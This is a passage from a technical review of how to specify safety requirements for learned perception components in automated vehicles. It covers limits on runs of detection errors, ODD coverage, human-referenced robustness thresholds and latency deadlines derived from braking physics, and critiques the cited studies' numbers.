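An accuracy requirement cannot replace a limit on consecutive wrong frames. Suppose a detector works perfectly except on one faded stretch of road each hour, where it is wrong for two seconds. It gets 200 of 360,000 frames wrong, so its accuracy is 99.94%, but those 200 frames are consecutive and exceed the limit of 143. If the car's estimated position is off by more than 0.66 metres throughout, perception violates its requirement once an hour, which is more than 200 million times the permitted rate.

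Shahbeigi and colleagues require an accuracy of 0.889 rather than 0.973. This permits a frame error rate of 0.111, about four times their own limit of 0.027. They explain that they balanced the stricter figure against architectural mitigations and the results of offline validation. The tracker is a plausible mitigation, since it can smooth out isolated errors. But they do not quantify either reason, so readers cannot derive 0.889 from 0.973. They defer the full technical derivations to a follow-up paper for lack of space, and no such paper seems to have appeared by October 2026. The permitted error rate of 0.111 is within the capped limit of 0.24, but they do not use that limit to justify it.

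The study also has a rule for systematic failures, which certain inputs trigger every time. It argues that developers must eliminate these failures because probabilities can't control them, and that any reproducible failure during validation invalidates the earlier assumptions. This rule is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 0.889. A model that no longer learns after release always gives the same answer to the same image, so every error in its test set is reproducible. The rule is workable only if it is limited to failures that last long enough to matter, and engineers would have to write that limit into the requirement.

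### Recall, precision and position error

The study derives two more scores, recall (the share of real markings that the detector finds) and precision (the share of reported markings that are real). To set them, it first limits how often the detector may report nothing. The limit also counts frames where reporting nothing is correct because there is no marking, since the tracker has to extrapolate in those frames too.

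The limit is 0.798, which comes from treating frames as independent (0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰). For wrong frames, the study assumed that errors make further errors more likely. The same growth formula would have given a limit here of about 0.08.

From the limits of 0.798 and 0.027, Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that recall must exceed 0.910 and precision 0.995. Whether these values are sufficient depends on how many frames contain a marking. If 900 of 1,000 frames contain one, a detector exactly at both thresholds misses 81 markings and reports about four that do not exist. That makes 85 wrong frames, but the limit of 0.027 allows only 27. The detector stays within both limits only if about 22% to 29% of frames contain a marking. A forward-facing camera on a motorway should have one in view far more often.

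The other two thresholds also make the accuracy requirement of 0.889 redundant, because any detector that meets them has an accuracy of at least 0.905, whatever the share of frames with markings.

The last score measures how accurately the detector locates the markings it finds. The study requires their mean squared error to be below 0.66 metres, to match the limit on lateral error. But mean squared error is measured in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 m², a constant error of 0.81 metres would pass.

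Shahbeigi and colleagues chose the squared error because it penalises large deviations, but its mean does not limit the worst case. A detector that is exact for 54 minutes of an hour and two metres off for the other six has a mean squared error of 0.4 m² and passes easily. The perception requirement was better in this respect because it limited how long the error could stay above 0.66 metres.

### Limiting runs of errors directly

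Requirements can restrict the pattern of errors as well as their average. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) gives two examples: a maximum number of successive errors and an equal distribution of errors across classes of input. A single correct frame restarts the count of successive errors, so a detector that was wrong for 143 frames, right for one and wrong for another 143 would still comply with the study's limit.

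Limiting the number of errors within a period closes this loophole. PRISM is a program that calculates probabilities from a model of a system. Its manual, *Property specification*, gives a formal example of such a limit, in which the probability of more than five errors in the first 100 time units must be below 0.1. NASA translates FRET sentences with probabilities into PRISM's language, so engineers can write a similar limit in FRET if they define the error counter.

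Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses a count in a fully worked calculation. His example, from NASA, is a warning system for aircraft on the ground. The AI component must confirm each "No Entry" sign from 12 consecutive camera images. Although aviation normally assigns failure probabilities to hardware but not to software, Pai assigns one to the learned detector because its inputs, and therefore its wrong answers, occur with certain frequencies.

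The safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The component confirms a sign when the model detects it in at least six of the 12 images, so it fails when the model misses seven or more. If each image has the same independent probability p of a miss, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

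where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. This reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124. Pai leaves a margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, which corresponds to a recall of 0.9. At that value, the formula gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

He also calculates that the developers need at least 26,393 independent samples for the measured error rate to have at most a 0.1% chance of differing from the true rate by more than 0.012. He calls this figure pessimistic and suggests that other statistical methods could reduce it.

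Pai acknowledges that consecutive images of the same sign are not independent. He says he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify the component on real sequences, in which the images are related. But he also argues that any detector that meets the requirements will meet the safety objective. Recall alone does not guarantee this, because misses can cluster here as they can with stop signs. If a detector misses 10% of signs in all 12 images and finds the rest in every image, its recall is 0.9, but it fails to confirm 10% of signs, which is 500 times the permitted rate.

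Pai's list still excludes this detector because the list keeps the original limit on missing a whole sign. Testers cannot infer from the recall whether a detector meets that limit, so they must check it on complete approaches to signs. His calculation also leaves out false alarms, which he says makes the current requirements too optimistic.

### What traceability achieves

Shahbeigi and colleagues present their work as the first detailed case study of how to specify effective and traceable requirements for a learned component. They do achieve traceability. A table links every requirement on the model to those above it and to the paragraph that justifies the link, so a reader can find the exact point at which a permitted error of 0.027 becomes 0.111. A reader could not find that point in a specification that only required an accuracy of 0.889. If a team later measures how long lane-detection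 errors actually last, it can also use the table to see which figures it has to recalculate.

Effectiveness also requires a satisfaction argument for each link, as Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggested. FRET lets users arrange requirements as parents and children, but *Plenty to FRET About* points out that the arrangement has no logical meaning, so it does not supply this argument. In a webinar on ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, Jama Software (2025) lists justification as a principle separate from traceability. By that standard, the lane-centring study has justified the form of its requirements better than the numbers in them.

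Until better numbers exist, a team could keep using the limit on lateral error to decide whether to accept the perception component. The team would replay recorded drives through the detector and tracker and count every period in which the estimated position was off by more than 0.66 metres for longer than 1.43 seconds. Accuracy, recall and precision would still help reject poor models early, but good scores would not be enough to accept a model.

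## Stating the operating conditions and the variation to be tolerated

York's requirement template opens with a field for the context, such as a dry motorway in daylight. A limit on lateral error means little if that field is vague, because a lane detector that works on dry asphalt may fail in spray. Engineers must therefore describe the operational design domain (ODD) precisely enough to decide whether a situation falls inside it. They must also state how robust the component must be, meaning how far its inputs may vary before its performance is allowed to drop.

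### From road conditions to pixels

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that an ODD can limit weather, place and time of day, and can also specify which traffic or road features must be present or absent. A car maker might write "motorways, daylight, no heavy rain". But the model receives only pixels, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a system's ODD boundaries do not always match the boundaries in the data that matter to the model.

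The stop-sign requirement SR1 covers signs up to 80 metres away. If a sign is 75 centimetres wide and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sign appears about 9 pixels wide at 80 metres (1,000 × 0.75 / 80) and about 38 pixels wide at 20 metres. If pre-processing halves the image width to save computing time, the distant sign shrinks to less than 5 pixels wide. The ODD is the same, but the model's task is harder, so engineers need to state the range in pixels as well as in metres.

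*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) does this for a system that finds intruders in camera images. Some of its conditions translate the system's ODD into image properties, and others follow from technical choices:

- objects cover between 20 and 400 square pixels, and 95% of them cover at most 100;
- their positions are spread evenly over the image;
- the main patterns in the image have wavelengths above 20 pixels, which covers backgrounds from clear sky to complex grass;
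- the mean brightness lies within a set range.

A program can check the brightness of a single image, but it needs a whole dataset to check the spread of positions. While the system is running, it cannot measure an object that the detector has missed.

Aviation engineers have gone further in this direction. Road-vehicle developers usually build an ODD from driving scenarios, whereas *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) starts from the domain's defining parameters and the categories of data an application can encounter in operation.

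### Splitting the domain into parts

In their lane-centring study, Shahbeigi and colleagues write the ODD as a tree. Its main branches are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Weather is a branch of environmental conditions, and sun and rain are branches of weather. They label each attribute to show whether it is fixed, for example by regulation, or variable, and whether it affects the model.

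A partial operational domain (POD) is a subset of the ODD, such as motorway driving in sunshine. The study's thresholds for accuracy, recall and precision apply to a single starting domain, POD0. Engineers form further PODs by changing attributes step by step, for example from sun to rain. They then merge the trees, so that the weather branch contains both, and continue until the merged tree covers everything in the ODD that affects the model. Each requirement ends up paired with the PODs in which it must hold:

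(requirement i, {POD j, ..., POD k}).

AMLAS suggests developing performance and robustness requirements separately. In this scheme, a robustness requirement is a performance requirement with a list of PODs attached. This lets a team test each POD separately and see a poor result in rain even when the average is good.

However, the merged tree can look more complete than it is. If a team has tested sunny days and rainy nights, the tree contains sun, rain, day and night, although nobody has tested a rainy day or a clear night. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full specification of PODs to later work, which will have to record which values were tested together, not only the individual values.

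### A million combinations

Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Four well-chosen PODs would include every value once but leave the other 1,048,572 combinations untested. Testing every combination is infeasible. At 300 independent images per combination, enough to support a claimed error rate below 1%, the team would need to test about 315 million images without an error.

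*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, nevertheless requires developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the learned component's ODD, but that existing methods struggle when there are many parameters.

Experts can shorten the list by removing attributes that do not affect the model. Dropping five of the ten leaves 1,024 combinations. The lane-centring study keeps road surface quality because it affects lane detection, and gives ambient temperature as an example of an attribute that may not matter. Engineers tag what they exclude so that a reviewer can compare the PODs with the full ODD.

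The experts may be wrong about which conditions matter. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists extreme temperature among the factors that can degrade a car's camera. A temperature that doesn't affect the road markings may therefore still affect the camera's image of them.

The camera study uses situation coverage to limit the number of combinations. Situation coverage measures how many distinct external situations a set of tests includes, rather than how much code they run. The study sorts 22 sources of camera degradation into five groups and gives each source two or three states, such as normal, low or high for a lens scratch. It then lists the feasible combinations within each group: 72 for manufacturing differences, 36 for ageing, 108 for use, 12 for the environment and 24 for interactions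 with other parts of the car. Each combination supplies the conditions for one requirement, such as identifying pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead.

These grids total only 252 rows because the study never combines the groups. Combining them would give about 81 million rows. For example, the 252 rows cover a scratched lens and low light separately, but not together. Excluding infeasible combinations reduces the total far less. Judging by the states in the study's table, these exclusions removed 36 rows, all from the grid for use.

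Conditions from different groups can be more dangerous together than alone. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They varied five weather and sunlight parameters at three levels each, with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. One detector, YOLOv8, made its least stable predictions when dense fog coincided with the lowest sun position, and its performance fell further when part of the sign was also hidden. Testing six levels of each of the five parameters would require 31,104 scenarios.

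The experiment also shows that an operating condition can change the requirement as well as the image. Vassilev and colleagues use a formula that, with a one-second reaction time, gives a car at 30 mph a stopping distance of about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. They judged every scenario by the dry distance, including those with rain. A detector that first recognised the sign at 30 metres in the rain would therefore have passed, although the car would have stopped about 20 metres past the sign.

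York's grids have two other weaknesses. The study defines a "low" lens scratch as one that is tolerable for AI perception and a "high" one as one that impairs object detection, so a requirement to detect pedestrians despite a low scratch is met by definition. Engineers would need a physical measure, such as the share of the lens that is scratched. The study also leaves out factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because they do not alter the picture. The grids must include these factors if the component has a deadline.

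There is also little evidence that covering situations in this way finds more faults. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) noted that earlier work had produced manageable test sets but had hardly evaluated how well they find faults. The camera study is a position paper that uses illustrative expert input and reports no tests.

### Using human sight as the measure

Labelling a POD "frost" does not specify how much frost the component must tolerate. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay and colleagues base this limit on human performance, so changes to an image that do not affect a person's decision should not affect the model's either. They call this reliability, but it concerns robustness.

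They first needed a scale for how much an image has changed. The settings of an image filter are a poor scale, because brightening a dark picture makes objects easier to see and brightening a bright one makes them harder to see. Pixel-by-pixel differences also match human perception badly. Hu and colleagues use two existing measures of image quality. VSNR becomes infinite when a change is invisible to people. VIF compares the visual information in the altered image with the original and equals 1 when nothing has been lost. For an original image x and an altered image x′, the visual change is

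- Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1;
- Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

The scale runs from 0 (no harmful change) to 1 (complete loss of visual information). It works for noise, blur, brightness and colour, but not for geometric changes such as those caused by a tilted camera.

Two requirements use this scale. Let f be the model, f* the true labels, P the distribution of original images and T the distribution of pairs of original and altered images. **Correctness-preservation** requires that

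m(f, f*, T with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(f, f*, P),

where m is a performance measure such as accuracy. In words, the model must be at least as accurate on images altered up to the threshold t_c as on the originals.

**Prediction-preservation** requires that

s(f, T with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(f, T with Δv ≤ ε).

For a classifier, s is the share of altered images that receive the same label as their originals, and ε is a very small change. The model must therefore assign the same label under changes up to t_p as often as it does under changes of size ε. Engineers can check this on unannotated images because it does not depend on the true labels.

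To choose which image alterations to test, Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of what can go wrong in machine vision. Each entry names a part of the vision process (such as the light source or the observer), a property of that part, and a way the property can deviate. Defocus blur, for instance, corresponds to a change in the observer's focus. They kept 954 of the 1,470 entries, removing those about the algorithm, the number of observers or time. Two software libraries offered 50 alterations, of which 45 matched an entry and 31 could vary continuously. They took one per entry, which left eight: colour shift, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

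About 2,000 people recruited online then saw each image for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it contained a car. The experiment used 1,000 pairs of images for every alteration, and five people judged each image. No one saw two versions of the same image. Hu and colleagues sorted the answers by visual change and used a statistical test to find where performance fell significantly below performance on the original images.

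For frost, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84 and their consistency up to 0.91. A team can therefore write a numerical requirement for frost, such as "the accuracy of the component shall not decrease for Δv ≤ 0.84". The thresholds varied widely. Both were 0.48 for colour jitter, while for defocus blur they were 0.98 for accuracy and 0.94 for consistency. For brightness, the paper gives 0.80 and 0.86 in its text but 0.87 for both in its table, so a team would have to check the data before using either set of figures.

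The thresholds also apply only to the kind of image used to measure them. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, both frost thresholds were 0.61. A team that changes its camera's resolution may therefore have to repeat the experiment.

### How models have done against people

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Most of the shortfalls on the larger ImageNet pictures were small. With Gaussian noise, ResNet50 lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points of accuracy, with an upper confidence limit of about 1.45 points. A model passes only if that limit is zero or lower, so a model with no measured loss would also fail. Losses on the CIFAR-10 pictures were larger, from about 0.8 to 8 points.

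These results are dated, since the classifiers are from 2022 or earlier. In a larger comparison, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), Shen, Hu and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, tested newer models on 14 alterations and collected answers from 7,718 people. No model matched human accuracy over the whole range from no change to complete loss, and the gap was largest for blur. With Gaussian noise, three models did better than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85.

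A year later, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that models matched or outperformed people at recognising objects in distorted pictures. They invented six artificial distortions, such as pasting stickers over an object, because the web pictures used to train models already include ordinary blur and noise. The best model was far more accurate than the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory on three of the distortions, and about as accurate on the other three.

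These two results are compatible. Li and colleagues did not test the blur on which models had done worst, and they compared people with whichever of their 58 models was best under each condition, so their comparison does not show that any single model outperforms people under every condition. The people in their experiment also had 2.5 seconds to view each image, not 200 milliseconds, which makes the models' lead more impressive. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer systems have since replaced, so the gap may now be different.

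### Where the human measure falls short

Human tolerance may be too low a standard. If fog hides a pedestrian from people, the requirement does not cover detection in that fog, even though the car can still kill the pedestrian. Radar and lidar work in darkness where people cannot see, and the results of Li and colleagues suggest that even camera models can sometimes do better than people. The hazard analysis has to set the standard for such conditions. Either the component must detect pedestrians in fog of a stated density, or the ODD must exclude that fog. Human performance is more useful as a minimum within the ODD, though human performance after a 200-millisecond glance is a low minimum because a driver can usually look for longer.

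Both requirements are also relative. In the worked example in the paper by Hu and colleagues, a model satisfies correctness-preservation with an accuracy of one in three before and after brightening. A model that answered "car" to every picture would meet both requirements. Engineers therefore have to combine these requirements with an absolute limit, such as a maximum share of missed pedestrians.

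Average accuracy can also hide a change in the types of error a component makes. Suppose that on 1,000 clear images a detector misses 20 pedestrians and raises 30 false alarms. Frost makes everything fainter, so on frosted versions of the same images the detector misses 45 pedestrians and raises five false alarms. Its accuracy is 95% both times, so it passes correctness-preservation even though it misses more than twice as many people. Prediction-preservation could reveal the problem, because at least 50 answers have changed. Shen and colleagues found a milder case, in which one model was more accurate than another on noisy images but changed its answers more often.

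A model can match average human accuracy while making errors on different images. Li and colleagues measured how far people and models made mistakes on the same images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and found values between 0 and 0.4. A model can therefore be as accurate as a driver overall and still miss a pedestrian whom any driver would see. The formulas in the paper by Hu and colleagues provide less on this point than its title suggests. A guarantee for every image within a range requires formal robustness proofs, which so far cover much smaller changes.

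Still images also leave out time. By removing the time-related entries from CV-HAZOP, Hu and colleagues excluded anything that develops from frame to frame. Frost on a lens persists across frames, so it can cause the long runs of errors that the lane-keeping requirements limit. Vassilev and colleagues address part of this gap by requiring the average confidence of five detectors to reach 0.75 before the car reaches its stopping distance, and to stay there as the car approaches. A robustness requirement for a moving car could take the same form, specifying the permitted frost and a deadline for the first correct detection.

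### What the conditions demand of the data

The PODs and tolerated ranges determine what data a team must collect. The National Academies committee recommends working from both ends: analysing a first set of data to see how it varies, and analysing the operational domain to see what the data should contain. For the four properties that AMLAS requires, the examples in this section lead to requirements such as these:

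- **Relevance:** Images for a lane detector on US highways show US markings through a windscreen, from the camera height used in the car. Artificial frost counts only if it resembles frost on the real lens.
- **Completeness:** Every POD has enough images to support a conclusion. At 300 for each of York's 252 camera situations, that is about 76,000 test images.
- **Balance:** Rare conditions have enough examples. If 1% of driving takes place on rainy nights, a random sample of 20,000 images contains only about 200 of them, so the team collects more.
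- **Accuracy:** Labelling errors are small compared with the permitted error. If annotators can misplace a lane marking by 10 centimetres, a measured error of 0.60 metres may really be 0.70, above the lane-keeping limit of 0.66. The test limit must then be 0.56.

Once a team adds rainy nights to balance its test data, the overall score no longer estimates performance on the road, where such nights are rare. The team should report a score for each POD and, if it needs an overall figure, weight the scores by how often each POD occurs.

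The number of images can also be misleading. Accuracy estimates assume that the images were chosen at random, as *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) stresses. Three hundred consecutive frames from one rainy drive are closer to one independent sample than to 300. A completeness requirement should therefore count separate drives or places as well as images.

Pai adds that developers must draw their data from a well-defined and validated operational design domain (ODD), and that the pre-processing or the wider architecture must ensure that the model receives only inputs from that domain.

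## Deriving a deadline from the physical situation

The operating conditions also determine how much time a component has. A car at 30 mph needs about twice the distance to stop on wet asphalt as on dry, according to the formula that Vassilev and colleagues used. Rain therefore leaves less time to recognise a stop sign and makes the sign harder to see. A requirement such as "process each image within 100 ms" has no clear connection to safety until engineers work out when the car must start braking for a stated speed, distance and road surface.

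To stop before hitting a stationary obstacle at distance d, a car moving at speed v must decelerate at v²/(2d) or more, and this minimum rises as the distance shrinks. *Dual Stress* (2026), a study of alarms for automated navigation, divides the required deceleration by the maximum available. Braking alone can't prevent contact once this ratio passes 1, so the deadline is the moment it reaches 1. The study counts an alarm as actionable only if it comes at least 0.1 seconds before the deadline. For a car at 40 mph that can brake at up to 4.9 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, the ratio reaches 1 at 32.6 metres from the obstacle, so the car must complete everything it does before braking while it is still farther away than that.

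### Where the time goes

Before the brakes take effect, a camera takes an image, the AI component processes it, and a tracker usually waits for more images to confirm that the object is real. Planning software then decides what to do, a message carries the command to the brakes, and the braking force builds up. The deadline applies to the total time for these steps, so the AI component's response time alone is not enough to determine whether the car meets it.

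*Accurate, Low-Latency Visual Perception for Autonomous Racing* (2020) describes a latency budget for a student racing car. The team simulated an emergency stop from 25 m/s and found that the car had to act on a landmark within 350 ms of it coming into view. The steps after perception needed 150 ms, which left 200 ms for perception. If those later steps had needed 200 ms, perception would have had only 150 ms, even with the same cameras and model.

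Perception usually takes the largest share of the computing time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, put it at 74% in a three-month field study of Pony.ai's self-driving cars. But some delays do not show up in measurements of computing time. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, a study of delays in self-driving software, split the reaction time into three parts:

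t_reaction = t_sensor + t_module + t_bubble.

Here t_sensor is the wait between an event and the next sensor reading, which can be up to 33 ms for a camera that takes 30 images a second and 100 ms for a lidar that scans ten times a second. t_module is the software's running time, and t_bubble is the time data wait before a program starts processing them. In Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the program that merges the sensors' results runs ten times a second to match the lidar, so data about an object that only the camera has detected may have to wait for the next run.

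Engineers commonly measure "end-to-end latency", which includes t_module and t_bubble but omits t_sensor. Liu and colleagues add that this measure assumes the software detects a change immediately, although it may need several frames to register a new object or revise a prediction.

Communication can also take up part of the available time. When a driver learns by radio that the vehicle ahead is braking, the response time includes the time needed to generate and deliver the message (*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, 2026).

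A warning system must alert people early enough for them to react. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) calculated how long pedestrians would have between an alert and a cyclist's closest approach. In 18 of 19 scripted scenarios, they had more than the 0.84 seconds an attentive pedestrian needs to react. In the other scenario, the cyclist swerved late and the alert came at the moment of closest approach. The calculation assumed no camera delay, so any real delay would reduce these times.

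### From distance to time per image

Hsiao, Hari and colleagues (2022), in *Zhuyi*, convert the available distance into a time limit for processing each camera image. Their model, developed at NVIDIA and Harvard, has two conditions. The distance the car covers while reacting and braking must fit into 90% of the gap, and its final speed must be at most 90% of the other vehicle's speed. For a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at constant speed v, the conditions reduce to

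v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ 0.9 × s,

where t is the reaction time, a the deceleration and s the distance to the obstacle. The reaction time is

t = l + K × (l − l0),

where l is the processing time per image, K the number of images the software needs to confirm an object, and l0 the processing time at which the system currently runs. Solving for l gives the longest tolerable processing time, (t + K × l0)/(1 + K).

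The following example uses their values of 4.9 m/s² for braking and K = 5, with l0 = 33 ms. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), the car needs 32.6 metres to brake.

| Distance to obstacle | 90% of it | Left for reacting | Reaction time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 45.0 m | 12.4 m | 0.69 s | 143 ms |
| 40 m | 36.0 m | 3.4 m | 0.19 s | 59 ms |
| 35 m | 31.5 m | nothing | none | none |

When the distance falls by a fifth, from 50 to 40 metres, the time per image falls by more than half, because the braking distance stays the same and the whole reduction comes out of the reaction time. At 35 metres, no computer is fast enough, because even without the 10% margin the car would have only 0.13 seconds for the entire chain.

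The requirement must then limit the vehicle's speed or set a minimum sensing range. If the whole chain takes half a second, a car that can see only 35 metres ahead must drive no faster than about 34 mph. To drive at 40 mph, it must detect obstacles at 46 metres. These requirements apply to the planning software and the sensors, and a faster processor does not meet them.

### Three corrections before using the formula

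Hsiao and colleagues define the reaction time as the time to perceive and confirm an object, so engineers have to subtract the time for the other steps separately. Suppose, for illustration, that waiting for an image and transferring it takes 65 ms, planning 50 ms, messages inside the car 10 ms and building up the braking force 200 ms. At 50 metres, these steps take 325 of the 692 ms available, which reduces the tolerable time per image from 143 ms to 89 ms.

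The confirmation delay is zero if the system keeps its current processing time (l = l0), even though processing five images at 33 ms each takes 165 ms. Subtracting l0 may make sense for an object the software is already tracking, but Hsiao and colleagues don't give this reason. For an obstacle that has just appeared, a safer formula is t = l + K × l. This lowers the limit at 40 metres from 59 ms to 31 ms, so a system that needs 33 ms per image is slightly too slow.

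The subtraction also makes the limit more lenient for slower systems. If the car in the example currently needs 100 ms per image, the original formula allows 115 ms at 40 metres, so the system passes. But processing five images would take half a second, and the car has only 0.19 seconds. The deadline should depend on the road and the car, not on the current speed of the software.

Hsiao and colleagues convert the time per image into a minimum frame rate by taking the reciprocal, so 143 ms becomes seven frames a second. However, a computer that works on several images in parallel can finish 30 a second while taking 200 ms over each one, which meets the frame rate but misses the 143 ms deadline. A requirement should therefore limit how old a result may be when it reaches the brakes, and state a frame rate separately if confirmation depends on one.

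### What the simulations support

Hsiao and colleagues tested their model with NVIDIA's driving software on a simulated three-lane road. In nine scenarios, other vehicles cut in, braked suddenly or moved aside to reveal a stationary obstacle. They ran the car at fixed rates from 1 to 30 frames a second to find the lowest rate that avoided a collision, then compared that rate with the highest their model had estimated for any camera during the drive.

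The estimates were above the minimum in every scenario. But in five of the nine, even one frame a second was enough to avoid a collision, so these scenarios could hardly have exposed an estimate that was too low. The most demanding scenario was a fast "cut-out", in which the car followed another vehicle at 40 mph until that vehicle changed lanes in front of an obstacle. It needed at least six frames a second, and the lowest estimate was 6.5. Each setting had ten runs, which is thin evidence for a margin of half a frame a second, because even ten runs without a collision would be compatible with a collision probability of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

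The estimated need for all three cameras combined never exceeded 32 frames a second, or 36% of the 90 they would deliver at full rate. Hsiao and colleagues conclude that the car could stay safe while processing only this share. However, their test set-up could only run all cameras at the same rate, so the simulations did not test the uneven division between cameras that the 36% assumes. They also leave to future work the cases in which a car is most likely to run out of time: hidden objects, perception errors and objects that the software has not yet detected.

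Another problem arises when the model runs in a moving car and must rely on predictions. The prediction software may produce many possible paths for a cyclist, each with its own tolerable latency. Hsiao and colleagues propose combining these latencies by taking a high percentile, such as the 99th. The maximum is the most optimistic choice, because it gives the car the most time per image, although they describe it as the most pessimistic. Suppose the cyclist rides straight on in 95 of 100 predicted paths, which gives the car 1,000 ms per image, and swerves into its lane in the other five, which gives it 150 ms. The 99th percentile is 1,000 ms, so the car would process images far too slowly if the cyclist swerved.

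The cautious value is the minimum or a low percentile. The researchers may have meant the percentile of the required frame rate, for which a high value is cautious. Their nine validation scenarios could not reveal the mistake because they used each vehicle's recorded path, which gave only one value to choose from. When the researchers combine the limits for different vehicles, they correctly take the smallest.

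### Deadlines found by delaying the car

Liu and colleagues found deadlines by experiment. In a simulator, they delayed the car's control command by more and more until it crashed.

| Situation | Speed | Distance | Latency at which a crash occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | 35 km/h | 10.0 m | 411 ms |
| Vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | 20 km/h | 10.0 m | 622 ms |
| Vehicle cuts in | 25 km/h | 4.7 m | 236 ms |
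| Obstacle emerges from behind another | 25 km/h | 3.9 m | 160 ms |

At these figures the car only just avoids a crash, so a requirement has to be stricter. The figures also depend heavily on braking. In the last case, the car travels 1.1 metres in 160 ms. To stop in the remaining 2.8 metres, it would have to brake at about 8.6 m/s² if the obstacle stayed where it was. At the 4.9 m/s² in the Zhuyi example, it would need 4.9 metres to brake, more than the whole gap. Depending on the braking assumed, the same scene can have a deadline of 160 ms or no deadline that a computer could meet, so engineers must state that assumption next to the deadline.

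The average response time is a poor guide to whether a car meets such deadlines. Apollo took 74 ms on average in the tests, well within all four deadlines, but its slowest response took 203 ms and would have missed the shortest. Heavy traffic makes missed deadlines more likely, because the software has more objects to process and the gaps between vehicles are smaller. In the Pony.ai study, the longest delays typically came in heavy traffic and near-accidents, and the researchers saw several cases in which slow lidar processing led to hard braking.

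Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither average nor maximum latency alone can express the safety requirement. A delay of 200 ms may be harmless on an empty road and fatal behind a braking lorry. Testers should therefore compare each response with the deadline that applied at that moment, and report how often the car missed its deadline and by how much.

Deadlines can also differ between objects in the same image. Apollo finishes detecting every object in an image before it passes any of them on, so detecting parked cars in the background may delay its response to a car cutting in. Liu and colleagues propose giving each object its own deadline and each message the earliest deadline among its objects. When time is short, their version of the software predicts the movements of obstacles within 20 metres first. With this and other changes, the slowest response fell to 124 ms, and the number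 of crashes in 329 rare and difficult simulated scenarios fell by about 93%. This is good evidence that delay was causing crashes in those scenarios, which the researchers chose because they require fast reactions.

### Late detection uses the same budget

A model can also miss the deadline by recognising an obstacle too late, however quickly it processes each image. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, include this delay in the condition for stopping in time:

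t_detection + t_network + t_model < s/v − v/(2a).

Here s is the distance at which the obstacle first becomes visible, and t_detection is the time from then until the camera takes the first image in which the model recognises it. The right-hand side is the same stopping calculation as before, without the 10% margin. The formula leaves out the delays from sensor transfer and the brakes' response because Sharma and colleagues wanted to compare a computer in the car with a remote server, and these delays are the same for both. Engineers who want an absolute deadline have to add them back.

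A medium-sized detector on a computer in the car took 95 ms per image. A larger one on a remote server took 29 ms, plus a typical 22 ms for the network. In simulated braking tests, the larger model detected obstacles almost 20 metres earlier. A car at 60 mph travels only 1.2 metres in the 44 ms saved on each image, so most of the gain must have come from the larger model recognising obstacles from farther away.

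In the 40 mph example, a model that takes 100 ms per image and recognises the obstacle at 50 metres meets the 143 ms limit for that distance. A model that takes 70 ms but does not recognise the obstacle until 40 metres exceeds the 59 ms limit for that distance. Choosing the second model because it is faster would make the car less safe.

Early recognition does not make up for every later delay. When Sharma and colleagues raised the network delay to between 55 and 65 ms, which was rare but realistic in their measurements, a fast-moving truck braked too late. With the rarest delays, trucks became unsafe even at 40 mph. They simulated these delays with stationary obstacles, so the results do not establish that a real network would be dependable enough for braking.

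Average recall is a poor guide to detection delay because a distant pedestrian who is too small for the model to detect in one image is usually too small in the next. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023), a study of robots working near people, estimates the number of images until the first detection from recall by assuming that images are independent. At a recall of 0.9, this gives an average of 1.1 images, which is too low for such a pedestrian. In the braking tests, both models detected pedestrians later than cars.

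Starting the clock at the first detection ignores this delay, so a requirement should start it when the obstacle becomes visible. For the 50-metre example, an engineer could write: "At speeds up to 40 mph on dry asphalt, the car shall brake at 4.9 m/s² or more within 0.69 seconds of a stationary pedestrian becoming visible at 50 metres." Nobody can observe that moment directly on the road, but Sharma and colleagues suggest estimating it from simulations or labelled recordings.

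### A delay by design

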